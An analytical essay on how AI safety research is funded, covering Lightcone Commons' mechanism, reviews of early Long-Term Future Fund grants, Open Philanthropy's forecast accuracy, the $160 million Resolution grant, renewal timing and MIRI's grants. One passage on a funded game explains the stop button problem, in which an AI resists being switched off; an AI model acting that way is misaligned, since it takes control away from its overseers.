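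Each evaluator on the platform submits a funding order, which serves the same purpose as the Recommenders' curves. It might fund a theory group first, up to a certain amount, then divide further money between that group and a benchmark team. Funders can give directly to projects or place evaluators in a funding order of their own, as Tallinn does with his Recommenders.

When two funders want the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka's launch post, gives an example in which one funder wants to support a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. If their budgets are equal, the first pays $50,000 in total and the second $100,000.

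This gives both funders a reason to hide their enthusiasm. If the first had pretended not to care about the project, the second would have paid the full $150,000, and the first would have kept $50,000 for something else. Mowshowitz admits that people can game the system to some extent but thinks it would be obvious if they did.

Several of the platform's rules depart from those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund:

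- An applicant doesn't need a Speculation Grant to get a full evaluation.
- Evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise and don't have to attend meetings.
- Matching pledges get no special treatment from the software.
- An individual can apply without first finding a fiscal sponsor.

Letting evaluators specialise should help a theorist if one of the evaluators knows the field, because someone who no longer has to skim 200 applications can spend an afternoon on a difficult one. But if no evaluator covers the subject, the theorist's application may never get a careful reading. A screening team reads and labels every application when it arrives, which reduces the risk that one is overlooked entirely.

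The evaluators also have a financial interest in attracting funders. They receive 2% of the money they direct, so someone who directs $2 million in a round would earn $40,000. Habryka hopes this will bring in better people, and it may well do so. It also means evaluators have to win the trust of funders, many of whom will know little about AI safety. An evaluator who puts most of the money into obscure mathematics could find this harder than one who backs familiar organisations.

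For urgent cases, a funder can give trusted people a budget to spend without waiting for the round. If someone spends $10,000 of this budget on a project, the first $10,000 allocated to that project in the next round refills the budget. The person who made the grant bears the risk that the evaluators will disagree. Habryka encourages funders to refill part of the budget when a project narrowly misses out in the round, and to give more to people whose early choices turn out especially well. He hopes that most successful applicants will eventually get some money within two weeks of applying.

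Applications for the first round closed on 22 August 2026. Habryka expected the round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million, including about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. Lightcone Commons has since decided the round's grants and published a report on them. The next decisions are due around 22 January 2027 and will cover applicants who missed the August deadline.

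## What became of the grants

A funder that backs unlikely projects should see many of them fail, and a few years later somebody can check whether they did. Karnofsky's 90% figure was a risk of failure that Open Philanthropy would accept in a single grant, not a forecast of its overall failure rate, so a lower rate wouldn't contradict it. But a very low rate would suggest that the funder was choosing safer projects than its policy implies.

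Very little of this checking has happened in public. The two most useful sources are an outsider's review of some early Long-Term Future Fund grants and Open Philanthropy's study of its own forecasts. Nothing comparable seems to exist for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### Twenty-three early grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere looked up what had become of the grants from two of the fund's rounds, November 2018 and April 2019. By then the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and sorted the other 23 by how well they had gone.

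| How the grant went | Grants | Money | Share of grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 26% | 22% |
| About as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 22% | 18% |
| Somewhat disappointing | 3 | $80,000 | 13% | 10% |
| Failed | 3 | $110,000 | 13% | 14% |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | $287,900 | 26% | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%), representing 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. That is a bit better than Sempere's own figure of a "30 to 40%" success rate. Part of him found the result disappointing, but he also thought it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk.

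The failure rate depends heavily on the six grants he could find little about. If all six failed, the fund had nine outright failures, or 39%. If none did, it had three, or 13%. Both figures are far below 90%. The six were also larger than the rest, at about $48,000 each compared with $30,000, so the review is less informative about the larger grants.

Sempere relied mainly on quick searches of Google and two online forums where many safety researchers post their work. When he followed up on some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. In a review like this, a theorist with two years of private notes would be much easier to miss than a YouTuber. He also had to judge for himself what the fund had expected, and he found its reasons for some grants unclear.

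Sempere put the grant for Robert Miles's videos in the top category. The nine videos Miles made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000 views, about five times as many as before. But Sempere noted that what probably mattered was whether the videos led to new researchers, donors or some wider change in society, and he couldn't tell. He rated a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow as a success of the expected size. According to the centre's organiser, the money kept it open until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved its events online.

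Grantees with experience in the kind of work they proposed seem to have done much better than the others. That is a reason to favour people with a track record, but Sempere pointed out that doing so tends to mean people must first work unpaid to show they can do the job.

He shared his verdicts on individual grants with some of the fund's managers but didn't publish them, partly because most people whose projects failed had probably taken a reasonable risk. Commenters told him the fund had changed a lot by 2021, so his figures may not apply to later grants. Nobody seems to have published a review on the same scale since. In 2024, one of the fund's managers wrote that better public retrospectives would be among his top priorities if he had more time.

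### How well Open Philanthropy predicted its grants

Open Philanthropy has better data because its staff wrote down many of their expectations in advance. They began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. An investigator recommending a grant could add a few predictions to the internal document, each with a probability and a date, and later mark them true or false.

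Some of these predictions were about ordinary progress, such as a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in two more European countries by 2018. Others were about how people would judge the work. One investigator gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would call a grantee's work "very good" after two years, and another gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant.

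*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 forecasts across all of the organisation's causes by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring. Staff had marked 743 as true or false, and slightly more than half of those (382) were true. The table groups Prieto's figures into wider bands.

| Probability staff gave | Forecasts scored | Came true | Share that came true |
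|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 86 | 15 | 17% |
| Over 20%, up to 40% | 133 | 44 | 33% |
| Over 40%, up to 60% | 251 | 133 | 53% |
| Over 60%, up to 80% | 224 | 151 | 67% |
| Over 80% | 49 | 39 | 80% |

Staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. The main exception was forecasts above 90%, of which only five of eight came true. After a reader suggested that staff might be slightly overconfident across the whole range, Prieto ran further tests and found evidence that they were.

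Good calibration doesn't require much insight into individual grants. If half of all predicted events happen, someone who always answers 50% will be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between grants. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A 70% forecast has a squared gap of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

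Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, which Prieto splits into three parts:

0.250 (uncertainty) + 0.004 (poor calibration) − 0.037 (resolution) = 0.217

Resolution measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Staff scored about 15% of the maximum, which is 0.25 here. The low score isn't surprising, since they made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes, but it matters to a funder whose method depends on telling a 10% chance from a 5% chance. For predictions given a probability of 10% or less, the average forecast was 6%, and 5 out of 44 (11%) came true. With only five events, the gap may easily be luck.

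The sample has other weaknesses. The person who wrote a forecast usually scored it too, and could score it generously without meaning to. Staff often left forecasts unscored until a grant came up for renewal, so the scored ones aren't a random sample. About half of the forecasts looked no more than two years ahead, and only 13% looked four years ahead or more, so many slow projects would not have had time to succeed.

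Prieto's slides for a workshop that June, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), add that forecasts didn't seem to be getting more accurate and that some colleagues didn't find them valuable. Coefficient Giving still has grantmakers predict the results of their grants but doesn't appear to have published newer accuracy figures. By contrast, GiveWell (2024) announced that it would analyse its own forecasts every year, after finding that it and the groups it works with were often too optimistic about timelines.

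### Milestones and hits

About half of Open Philanthropy's predictions came true, but that doesn't mean half of its grants succeeded. Most of the published predictions are about milestones, specific things that should happen by a certain date if a project goes to plan. A grantee can meet every milestone without producing a hit, which is a project that does enough good to make up for many failures.

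A hypothetical funder makes 40 grants and sets four milestones for each. The grantees meet 120 of the 160 milestones, and two of the projects prove enormously valuable. The funder can report that grantees met 75% of their milestones or that 95% of its grants were not hits. A second funder whose grantees met the same share of milestones but produced no hits would look just as good on the first measure. Prieto makes the related point in his slides that good foresight doesn't guarantee good decisions, because the probability of an event has nothing to do with its importance.

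A high success rate can still be a warning sign if the milestone is the risky part of the project. If a funder's theorists prove 90% of the theorems they attempt, they are probably choosing easy ones. Hiring three people on time, by contrast, is weak evidence about how ambitious their research is.

Open Philanthropy's staff rarely recorded forecasts about the kind of long shot that Karnofsky described. Only 44 of the 743 scored forecasts (6%) gave an event a chance of 10% or less, and some of those may have been about things going wrong. Alongside the forecasts about hiring, staff could have written "a 5% chance that this changes how AI companies train their models". A few hundred forecasts like that would reveal far more about hits-based giving than the existing ones do, though Open Philanthropy might have to wait ten years to score them.

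Sempere's sample is too small to show how often grants become hits, even if we could recognise every hit. If each grant has a one in ten chance of being a hit, 23 grants will include no hits about 9% of the time. If the chance is one in fifty, they will include none about 63% of the time. A sample with no hits would therefore count against the higher rate without ruling it out, and a sample with one hit would be consistent with either rate. The table fits Coefficient Giving's current, milder forecast, in which many grants do about as well as predicted.

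### From $143,000 to $160 million

Few small AI safety grants have led to something as large as Timaeus, a research group. It began as a six-month project on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside an AI system during training. The group uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that helps explain how such systems learn.

Timaeus got its first funding through Manifund, a platform that gives individual experts, called regrantors, their own budgets to grant as they see fit. According to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), several regrantors gave Timaeus $143,000 in August 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 that autumn, and Coefficient Giving gave it grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025.

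In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new nonprofit first called Sequent. Resolution's other founders came from the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Resolution combines mathematical theory with experiments and plans to use AI systems to do much of the research. Coefficient Giving then gave it $160 million. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the announcement of the grant to the week of 10 July.

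Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) calls the $160 million grant to Resolution the funder's largest ever AI safety grant. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

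Neither organisation states how many years the money should last, but Coefficient Giving gives the length of two other large grants in the same post: more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028, but its computing costs could vary so much that staff numbers aren't a good guide to how long its money will last.

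The grant complicates the earlier picture of Coefficient Giving as a funder that prefers experiments. In 2025 it set a high bar for theoretical work on agency, and a year later it made its largest AI safety grant to a group that puts theory at the centre of its plans. Resolution has since started a small agent foundations team. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, which announced it, expresses doubt that the work will be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon but still sees value in continuing. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* carried an advertisement for a senior manager who would help Resolution sustain "a culture of celebrating negative research results". A theorist there could perhaps spend two years on an idea that fails without having to apply for a grant partway through. Resolution's large budget would make that possible, but Resolution would still have to satisfy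 Coefficient Giving, its only funder at the start.

### Can a few successes prove a programme's value?

Manifund treats the Resolution grant as a return on its early investment. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. The result is a 53-fold return, which would make the original $143,000 worth about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in total. In an appeal for its 2026 programme, Manifund argues that a handful of good results "can prove the value of our program", since a hits-based funder expects only a few successes.

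This argument has some merit. If one grant did more good than the whole programme cost, and none of the others did serious harm, then the programme was worth its cost, however many of its grants failed. But the argument needs a reliable estimate of how much good that grant did, and Manifund's figure is fragile even if one accepts Manifund's approach.

The estimate counts the conditional money as if Resolution had already received it. Using only the guaranteed $108 million, the same method gives a 36-fold return and a value of about $5.15 million, just short of the $5.2 million budget. The estimate also leaves out dilution, the shrinking of early investors' shares when a company sells new shares to later ones. If Timaeus had been a company and had sold a fifth of itself each year, the 2023 investors' share would have shrunk by a fifth in each of the next three years, to about half its original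 size. The $7.6 million would then be about $3.9 million. The 20% is also a guess. Manifund considers it conservative because roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but Coefficient Giving described the grant as support for a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK institute. If Coefficient Giving would have given Irving the same amount without Timaeus, the right share is close to zero.

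We also do not know what would have happened to Timaeus without Manifund. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, said the early money meant that the group "could start months earlier", and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's much larger grant arrived only a few months later. If that grant would have come anyway, Manifund's money only let Timaeus start sooner, but if the early grant helped Timaeus get the later one, it deserves more credit. Manifund thinks that public comments from two of its regrantors probably helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If so, the larger grant is weaker evidence of the research's quality, because it was partly a result of the earlier approval.

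Any argument of this kind is open to selection bias. If a hundred funders with no skill each made ten grants, and each grant had a one in 200 chance of becoming famous, about five of the funders would have a famous grant to show donors. Manifund picked its examples after seeing how they turned out, with some help from an AI system that ranked the grants. However, Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* discusses some poor fits as well as its favourites, and Manifund publishes all of its regrants, so an outsider could draw a random sample and see how the typical grant did.

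The most serious difficulty is that a large grant is a cost. Investors who pay a high price for shares expect to make money, and if they are right, the company will eventually have profits to count. Coefficient Giving's $160 million pays for research that mostly hasn't happened yet. The grant is useful evidence that one well-informed funder has high hopes for the team, but that funder could be wrong.

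Resolution makes more modest claims about what its founders have achieved. Its launch post says that all of its research bets could fail and that none of the existing theory nonprofits, presumably including Timaeus, has yet affected how the most advanced AI systems work. But it credits Timaeus with connecting pure theory to practical applications in models with a billion parameters, which is research progress and not just funding. If AI companies start using methods based on this work and their systems become measurably safer, Manifund's regrantors will have a very strong claim to a hit. For now, they can fairly claim to have spotted a group early that several larger funders later wanted to support.

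### The $100,000 video game

In July 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $100,000 to Lone Pine Games, a small studio, to develop and market a game about the stop button problem. The problem is that an AI system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

Almost two years later, a critic went through the fund's public database and found no trace of the game. The studio had released one earlier game, a city simulator, which it had since abandoned. Miles had already explained the stop button problem in two popular videos in 2017. The critic thought the money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives, and doubted that donors knew what they were paying for. The critic also complained about independent researchers who had received grants and published no papers, and called for a thorough evaluation of the fund's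 record.

The manager who had evaluated the grant agreed that it looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. He had approved it when money was unusually plentiful and good projects were hard to find. He also argued that most new software ventures produce nothing, and that $100,000 would pay a good engineer at market rates for only about two to five months. A second manager pointed out that the fund's average grant was less than a hundredth the size of GiveWell's, so nobody should expect the same depth of analysis. A third said the fund had not paid the money in stages and would now try to tie payments for such a project to concrete results. He added that agreeing on those results could double the time needed to evaluate an application. He believed the studio had put in the hours it promised.

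The managers disagreed about whether the idea had been any good. One thought educational games were probably doomed. He cited a well-made game about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. It attracted more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days but, as far as he knew, had no lasting effect on AI safety. The manager who had approved the grant knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through that game, and guessed it had been worth at least $100,000.

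But the fund needed a success to be worth much more than that. If a new studio has a one in ten chance of making a game as good as the paperclip game, a $100,000 grant breaks even only if such a game is worth $1 million. The manager gave no upper limit, so he may well have thought it was worth that much. It is more useful to debate that value than whether the studio delivered, because most long shots fail even when they are reasonable.

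To tell them apart, we'd want to know what the manager believed in July 2022. A written forecast would help if it gave the chance that the studio would finish the game, the likely number of players and a rough value for reaching them. If he gave it a 10% chance and about one in ten similar grants worked out, he judged the odds well even though this one failed, but he judged them badly if he gave it 70% and most similar grants failed. We'd also want to know what else he could have funded with the same money, since even a grant with well-judged odds is a mistake if a better one was available.

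The critic's evidence can't settle this because it concerns one grant chosen for looking bad, just as Manifund's concerns one chosen for looking good. In the same year, the fund also gave $316,000 to the training programme that became MATS, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) report. The critic judged researchers by whether they had published papers, which would be a risky test for a funder of slow work.

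The call for an evaluation was more persuasive, and several people in the discussion supported it. One suggested spending about 2% of the fund's money on outside evaluators. The fund paid out $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, so 2% would be about $243,000. That would provide roughly $740 for each of the 327 grants, enough for a quick search like Sempere's. If the evaluators looked at only 30 grants chosen at random, they would have about $8,000 for each, enough to interview the grantees, read their unpublished work and ask an expert whether any of it was good.

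## How long grants last and how renewal is decided

A slow project might not be ready for a fair review for several years, but the researcher has to ask for more money before the current grant runs out. How early they have to ask depends on the length of the grant and how long the next decision takes, and the three funders differ on both.

| | Coefficient Giving | Long-Term Future Fund (now closed) | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
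|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One to five years in eleven AI grants from 2016 to 2023 | Mostly a year or less in its published examples | A sum for general support, which lasts as long as the grantee can make it last |
| Time to decide | Usually one to three months, then a week or two for approval | Median 29 days, average 54 | Up to about five months after the deadline, with payment later |
| Renewal | A new recommendation, sometimes well before the old grant ends | A new application, which tended to face a higher bar | A new application, judged largely by different people |
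| How support ends | Sometimes with an exit grant, in one case about a year's money | The fund turned down the next application | The next round leaves the grantee out |

When one of the two smaller funders refuses a renewal, the grantee's notice is the time left before the current grant runs out. A grantee who applies late may get none.

### Lengths in the public records

EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025, including those of the Long-Term Future Fund. Visitors can filter them by fund, date, recipient and size, but not by length. The fictional examples that the Long-Term Future Fund published in August 2023 give a rough idea of how long grants last. Eleven of the 20 examples have a stated length, ranging from two weeks to a year, with a median of six months.

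Eight of the nine borderline cases that the Long-Term Future Fund published in November 2024 also include a duration. The median is nine months, the shortest is three months, and only one, a three-year doctorate, is longer than a year. Both samples are small, and the managers had altered the details.

At least four of the 13 grants in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) round covered a year or more. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel received $30,000 to study self-reference using abstract mathematics, which the manager expected to pay for about a year and a half of research, or about $20,000 a year.

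Open Philanthropy gave a length for each of these AI grants:

| Recipient | Year | Amount | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1.11 million |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | 2017 | $2,400,000 | 4 years | $600,000 |
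| MIRI | 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25 million |
| AI Impacts | 2018 | $100,000 | 2 years | $50,000 |
| CHAI, for students and postdocs | 2019 | $200,000 | 2 years | $100,000 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for work with CHAI | 2019 | $705,000 | 2 years | $353,000 |
| MIRI | 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.33 million |
| MIRI | 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3.85 million |
| CHAI | 2021 | $11,955,246 | 5 years | $2.39 million |
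| Center for AI Safety | 2023 | $1,866,559 | About 1 year | $1.87 million |

The median length of the eleven grants is two years. Eight of them supported MIRI or CHAI, which Open Philanthropy funded repeatedly, so we can't infer the usual length of its AI grants from this list. The list does show that long grants can be small. Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts, which studies strategic questions about AI risk, only $50,000 a year, but for two years at a time. Long grants were not only for new centres, since Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) describes four years of support for an existing institute.

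### A six-month stipend, month by month

A hypothetical theorist received a six-month stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022 and wanted no gap in her income. The fund's average response time was 54 days. Allowing about a month more for legal checks and payment, she had to apply again about three months before her money ran out, halfway through the grant. The table compares her with a second hypothetical grantee, who was building a benchmark on the same terms.

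| Month | Theorist | Benchmark builder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads earlier attempts and picks a definition to test | Writes the first test tasks |
| 2 | Works through simple cases, which look promising | Tries the tasks on one AI system |
| 3 | Finds a case that breaks the definition, and has to apply for renewal | Has scores for several systems, and has to apply for renewal |
| 4 | Works out why the definition failed | Checks the scores and fixes bad tasks |
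| 5 | Tries a second definition | Publishes the benchmark |
| 6 | Has a result worth writing up, or doesn't | Starts the next project |

The theorist could honestly report in her application that she had ruled out one idea, while the benchmark builder could attach a table of scores. If the fund replied in its median time of 29 days, the theorist could have waited until about the end of month four to apply, but she couldn't know in advance how quickly it would reply.

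If she had been refused, she would have had about a month of money left. Coefficient Giving can take four and a half months from an applicant's first short note to payment, so to have a grant from there as a fallback, she would have needed to send the note about six weeks into her stipend.

Doubling the stipend to twelve months would have tripled the time she had before applying for renewal. The wait for a decision would still be about three months, so she would apply after nine months instead of three.

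The test for renewal varied between grantees. The Long-Term Future Fund gave HIPE, a British group that helps civil servants have more useful careers, a two-year grant towards the cost of a staff member. The fund's managers knew that HIPE had no reliable way to track its impact, and hoped to see a fuller evaluation if it asked for more funding. HIPE therefore had much longer to produce evidence than someone on a six-month stipend would have.

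Applicants can't yet plan firmly around the Transformative AI Fund, the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, because EA Funds hasn't published target response times and warns that replies will be slower at first. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000. A $150,000 grant could in principle last three years for a researcher who can live on $50,000 a year, and one year for a researcher who needs $150,000.

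A second grant for the same slow project may also be hard to get from the new fund, which aims to help individuals and organisations start something new. A theorist entering the third year of work on an unsolved problem isn't doing that, though the fund's stated scope doesn't forbid such a grant.

### New judges every round

Applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 Main Round closed on 22 April, and the round is due to pay out by the end of the year. Suppose a small theory group received a grant from the previous round in December 2025, with enough money for one year. To be paid again by December 2026, the group had to apply by 22 April, about four months after the last payment arrived. With enough money for two years, it could have waited until April 2027, if the fund kept the same calendar.

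The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires past grantees to submit a new application and warns them that an earlier grant doesn't mean they will get another. It also changes the Recommenders, and often the procedure, from one round to the next. Applicants who miss the deadline go into the next round and could wait well over a year for a main grant, though a Speculation Grant could fund them in the meantime.

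Changing the judges makes continuous funding less likely but gives rejected applicants another chance. Suppose a theorist needs one of twelve Recommenders to champion her work, and each independently has a 10% chance of doing so. Her chance of finding at least one champion is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. The table compares a panel that is replaced every year with one whose members and opinions never change.

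| Over three rounds | New panel each time | Same panel |
|---|---|---|
| Funded in all three | 37% | 72% |
| Funded at least once | 98% | 72% |

Turnover is partial (Mowshowitz has served in four rounds), and Recommenders can read what a grantee has done since the last round, so the true figures for such a theorist would lie somewhere in between. But rotation spreads grants across more people while making it harder for any one of them to plan for three years. That suits a funder who wants many different bets, but it is a poor fit for a slow project that needs its funding approved several times.

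### Five years for a new centre

In 2016, Open Philanthropy took the opposite approach at Berkeley, committing five years of funding to launch CHAI under Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Russell did not plan to announce such a centre without substantial new money, and Open Philanthropy thought long-term support would help him recruit. An American doctorate takes about five years, so a five-year grant lets a professor offer a new student a project that may take the whole degree.

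Open Philanthropy could still check the grant's progress against a forecast. It had recorded a 50% chance that, after two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of its technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field. Staff could learn from the result without having to decide then whether to keep funding the centre. In Manso's terms, this gives some feedback without threatening a researcher with an early loss of funding.

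Open Philanthropy added money for particular purposes while the five-year grant was still running. In 2019, it gave $200,000 for graduate students and postdocs, and $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university research groups, for its work with CHAI. Part of that $705,000 paid for machine learning researchers for a year.

The 2021 renewal was more than double the original grant and also ran for five years. Open Philanthropy explained that the commitment would let CHAI expand its research and student training. It cited no results from the first grant, though its staff may well have studied them privately. The public explanation doesn't show whether CHAI earned the renewal through its research, its students or its reputation, or whether a less prominent centre would have received a similar one.

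Russell was already eminent when Open Philanthropy funded CHAI, and Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused on the risks it cared about, so the grant was not a test of patience with unproven people. A five-year commitment is also much easier to make to a university centre, which can change topics and replace staff, than to one person with one idea.

### MIRI's four grants

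Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI is a better test, because Open Philanthropy's staff doubted the research from the start. MIRI was working mainly on agent foundations, and in 2016 it chose five recent results for Open Philanthropy to review. Eight outside academics and four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, assessed the work. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

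Most of the reviewers thought the work was technically difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It concluded, with some hesitation, that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it could fund. It decided against a larger grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

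Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving AI systems the right goals long before most people took it seriously, and it wanted a greater variety of approaches in the field.

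MIRI had predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If that was right, the reviewers' reaction was weak evidence of failure. But the prediction would also have given MIRI an excuse for poor work, so it doesn't settle who was right.

The renewal terms were unusually helpful to a slow project, because they probably let MIRI plan further ahead than its funding lasted. The grant was for one year, but MIRI (2016) told its supporters that there was a strong chance of renewal. Open Philanthropy planned a deeper reassessment after two years, because it thought a longer period was better for answering its main questions. It would then want either a stronger case that the theory was relevant, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other sign of impact.

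Open Philanthropy renewed its grant to MIRI after about a year, for three years at more than twice the annual amount. The main reason was one outside review. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation was very positive about MIRI's work on logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In line with hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy renewed the grant despite remaining sceptical overall, because it now had a more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

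Open Philanthropy was lucky not to have made a final decision on MIRI in 2016, because it would have had no independent opinion on logical induction, the result that later changed its mind. Logical induction was one of the five results in the 2016 review, but it was unpublished and MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so the outside academics did not review it.

The evidence behind the later grants is less clear. In 2019 and 2020, Open Philanthropy let a committee on support for effective altruism set the amount of each grant by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy said that its view of the basic pros and cons had hardly changed, and it cited no new research result in either year. Yet the 2020 grant was worth about three times as much per year, on average, as the 2017 one.

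The 2017 grant still had about 20 months to run when the 2019 grant arrived, and about six months when the 2020 grant came. A funder who renews this early can let a grantee plan far ahead without committing to five years at once, because the grantee always has money while the funder decides.

Even so, MIRI had to raise money elsewhere. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) notes that Open Philanthropy usually prefers not to provide more than half of an organisation's funding. By 2020 it was providing about 60% of MIRI's expected budget, according to MIRI (2020), and other funders were still unpredictable. MIRI had counted on $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative that year but received $300,000.

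MIRI is an example of tolerance toward a grantee, but an unusual one, because Open Philanthropy's staff had talked to MIRI's researchers for years, shared many of their values and admired their earlier role in the field. A theorist with equally unimpressive reviews and none of those advantages might not have received the first $500,000. Open Philanthropy also said that it would not generally make such a large grant to a laboratory based on one good review.

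### Exit grants

When Open Philanthropy stopped supporting an organisation, it sometimes made a final payment called an exit grant. In 2023 it made one to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy. According to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*, the payment was meant to cover about a year of the center's operations.

An exit grant doesn't necessarily mean the grantee failed. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Research — Exit Grant* describes a $150,000 payment to a group that wanted to improve how science works. Open Philanthropy had given the group $300,000 over two years, but had since paid less attention to science policy than it expected and no longer felt able to evaluate the work properly. The exit grant equaled one more year of funding at the old rate. A grantee can't prevent this kind of exit, because the decision depends on the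 funder's interests and expertise.

Sometimes Open Philanthropy found a replacement instead. It ended its funding programme for university groups on the day it announced the closure, but handed responsibility for most AI safety groups to Kairos, an organisation that specialises in supporting them.

A promised exit grant could also make researchers more willing to attempt slow work. In the three-year example earlier, the slow plan was worth 0.76 and the safe plan 1.91 when the funder had a 30% chance of renewing someone with no visible result. If the same funder promises another year's money whenever it refuses to renew, a theorist who passes the first review can finish the project even if she fails the second. The slow plan is then worth 1.95 and the safe plan 2.22, so the safe plan is still better, but by a much smaller margin. A theorist who fails a review also has a year to find another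 job.

This would be expensive for a funder with many grantees, and both exit grants described here went to organisations. Even two or three months' extra pay would help an individual on a six-month stipend, because it would at least cover the wait for another funder's decision.

### What short grants are good for

A funder with a fixed budget can try more people if each grant is short, and it is much easier to take a chance on someone with uncertain plans for one year than for five. In 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Stag Lynn, who had won a gold medal in the Latvian mathematics olympiad, $23,000 to spend a year improving his technical skills. The manager who recommended the grant admitted that he didn't yet know which projects Lynn would pursue.

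Short trials can be a better way to find exceptional people. Suppose a funder can pay for twelve years of work, and one applicant in ten is exceptional. It could fund four people for three years each, or fund eight people for one year and renew two for another two years.

- With four long grants, the chance of funding at least one exceptional person for three years is about 34%.
- With eight trials, the chance that at least one of the eight is exceptional is about 57%, but the funder also has to keep the right person.

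If the funder chose the two at random, it would keep an exceptional person only 19% of the time, so the trials would be worse than the long grants. To do better, it has to keep someone exceptional in at least 60% of the cases where there is one. A year may be enough to spot an exceptional benchmark builder, but it is much less likely to be enough for a theorist unless someone on the funder's side understands the unfinished work.

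Short grants also limit how much money a funder can lose on weak work, and let it redirect its money when the field changes. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, written by a fund manager, suggests that full-time grantmakers find it hard to change direction quickly, partly because of their past commitments. A funder that had put all its money into five-year grants in 2021 would have had very little left for problems that became urgent in 2023.

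General support partly solves this, because it lets the grantee change direction instead of the funder. CHAI's possible topics in 2016 ranged from how machines could learn human values by observation to the nature of those values, and Open Philanthropy didn't insist on any of them. This approach works if the grantee has good judgement, but otherwise the extra freedom makes the loss larger, and a shorter grant is better protection.

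### If transformative AI is near

Slow research is also less useful if transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did, arrives before anyone can use the results. In its 2016 review of MIRI, Open Philanthropy reported a strong consensus among its technical advisers that agent foundations research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten of those years have passed and deep learning has advanced enormously, so that outcome looks considerably more likely now than it did then.

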